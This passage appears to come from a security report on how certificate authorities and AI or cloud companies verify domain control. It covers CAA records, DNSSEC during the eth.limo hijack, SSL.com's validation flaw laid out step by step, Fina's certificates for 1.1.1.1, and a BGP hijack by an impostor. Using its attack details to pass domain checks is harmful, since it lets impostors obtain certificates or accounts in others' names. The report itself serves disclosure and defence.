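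Google recommends restrictive CAA records that name the owner's account at a CA. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the record cannot prevent a certificate from being issued during the hijack, but once the owner restores it, the attackers can no longer exploit the cached domain check. The CA has to look up the CAA record again before it issues another certificate, even if it does not repeat the domain check. If Northmere's record allowed Let's Encrypt without naming an account, and the attackers had passed their check there, the record would permit their next order too.

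Google also advises owners to watch the certificate logs for every domain they hold, including unused ones and those with regional endings. A company may monitor its main .com domain but forget a .as domain it registered years ago to protect its name.

#### A hijack that DNSSEC blunted

A domain's DNSSEC signatures can still protect users after attackers change its name servers. On 17 April 2026 somebody replaced the name servers of eth.limo, a service that connects ordinary browsers to websites with blockchain names. The domain used DNSSEC, and many resolvers had saved a copy of its key's fingerprint. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* (2026) reports that resolvers that verified signatures returned an error, while the others returned the attackers' false records.

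CAs had been required to verify these signatures for about a month, so a CA should also have refused the attackers a certificate. The protection may have been only temporary, because someone who can change a domain's name servers can often replace the fingerprint too. The genuine fingerprint then survives only until the saved copies expire. A few hours of errors would still give the owner time to react, and would keep visitors who see them from sending their passwords to the attackers.

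### Wrong certificates without any hijack

A CA can also issue a certificate to the wrong person because of a mistake in its own software. SSL.com, an American CA, used to let applicants name a contact email address in a TXT record at their domain. It sent a code to that address, and whoever returned the code passed the check. In April 2025 a researcher showed that SSL.com's software then approved the wrong domain:

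1. The researcher published a TXT record at a test domain, naming a mailbox at aliyun.com.
2. SSL.com sent a code to the mailbox, and the researcher returned it.
3. SSL.com's software recorded aliyun.com, the domain of the email address, as one the researcher controlled.
4. The researcher ordered a certificate for aliyun.com and received it.

SSL.com issued a certificate for aliyun.com, which belongs to Alibaba's cloud business, to a researcher who had only a mailbox there. The researcher didn't need a false route, a forged DNS answer or a stolen password. SSL.com revoked the certificate and disabled the validation method. Checking from many places would not have helped, because the software had received genuine answers and handled them incorrectly. Google's Workspace flaw of 2024 similarly let someone prove control of one thing and be treated as controlling another.

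In another case, Fina CA skipped the check altogether. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina told Cloudflare that it had made them for internal testing. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had misused them. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. It is more worrying that Cloudflare, which knows a great deal about certificates, took about a year and a half to learn of the first one. Cloudflare admits that it should have noticed sooner.

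### Hijacks and customer checks

No published report of these attacks describes a criminal using a hijack to pass a customer check at an AI or cloud company. In one case from July 2025, however, an impostor passed a customer check and used the resulting account to hijack routes.

LACNIC (2026), the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that an impostor posed as a small Indonesian internet provider to get a large multinational carrier to carry false routing announcements. The impostor used forged documents and a domain name similar to the provider's real one. The carrier connected the new customer without verifying the company's identity or its ownership of the domain. Over the next few days, the impostor hijacked some of LACNIC's own addresses three times, for about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

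LACNIC noticed the problem because a user could not send email. Its staff at first took it for a routine fault, and investigators later suspected the Indonesian provider, which was also a victim. The carrier cut the connection after the registries and the provider had established the fraud. LACNIC thinks the attacker was testing how far false routes would spread. The attacker had avoided announcements that RPKI would mark as invalid, and loosely written ROAs made this easier.

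A domain check could have helped the carrier only if it tested the provider's real domain, which the carrier needed to find in the address registry's records. The impostor controlled the lookalike domain and could have published any token there. LACNIC similarly recommends calling the contacts listed in the registry, checking the age of the applicant's domain and whether it resembles another, and rejecting letters of authorisation because they are easy to forge. A cloud company that received an application from northmere-security.example could take the same precautions before it provided five hundred chips.

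The September registry attackers could probably have passed an AI company's check too. While they controlled .gh, they could have published a TXT token for any domain under it, and 90 minutes is plenty of time to complete OpenAI's verification. They would have needed a victim with a .gh domain and a reason to claim that domain at OpenAI, so the attack would have been useful in fewer cases than a certificate for a Google website. But the verification would not have appeared in any public log.

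### Attacks that nobody noticed

These are the cases that somebody noticed. People complain when their money disappears or their email stops working, and a certificate normally leaves a public record. The Virtualizor attacker was conspicuous, diverting traffic for hours at a time and covering 26 names with one certificate. Someone who needed to pass only one domain check could withdraw the false route after a few minutes. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent long and clumsy attacks, and they are too few to show how often domain checks fail.

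Curator, a company that protects websites against attacks, found that 38.2% fewer networks carried out hijacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). Curator credits the spread of ROAs, which is plausible because the number of networks responsible for route leaks, a routing error that ROAs do not prevent, fell by only 6.4%. But Curator counted only the hijacks it could see. ROAs also stop careless mistakes more reliably than they stop someone who forges the origin, so the total could fall sharply even if skilled attackers were about as active as before.

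Some hijackers pick addresses whose owners are unlikely to notice. Herdes and colleagues examined several hijacks from spring 2026 reported by Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse. The hijacker announced address blocks that appeared to be unused, so no website would go down and cause customers to complain. The hijacker also invented paths through unrelated companies, including Cloudflare.

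Even the count of 32 certificates from the registry attacks may be too low. iTnews compared the public logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, so it could not have found any that Google had missed. Google warned that it could not guarantee it had identified every affected domain. Someone else could still search the logs again.

Only the AI companies can make that search for domain claims on their own services. OpenAI and Anthropic could list every verification they completed for a .gh, .sl or .as domain around the dates of the September attacks, then ask each domain's owner, through a contact they already had, whether the claim was theirs. They could do the same for any domain whose name servers were in an address block that someone is known to have hijacked. The list would probably be short, and checking it would be an easy way to find out whether this has already happened.
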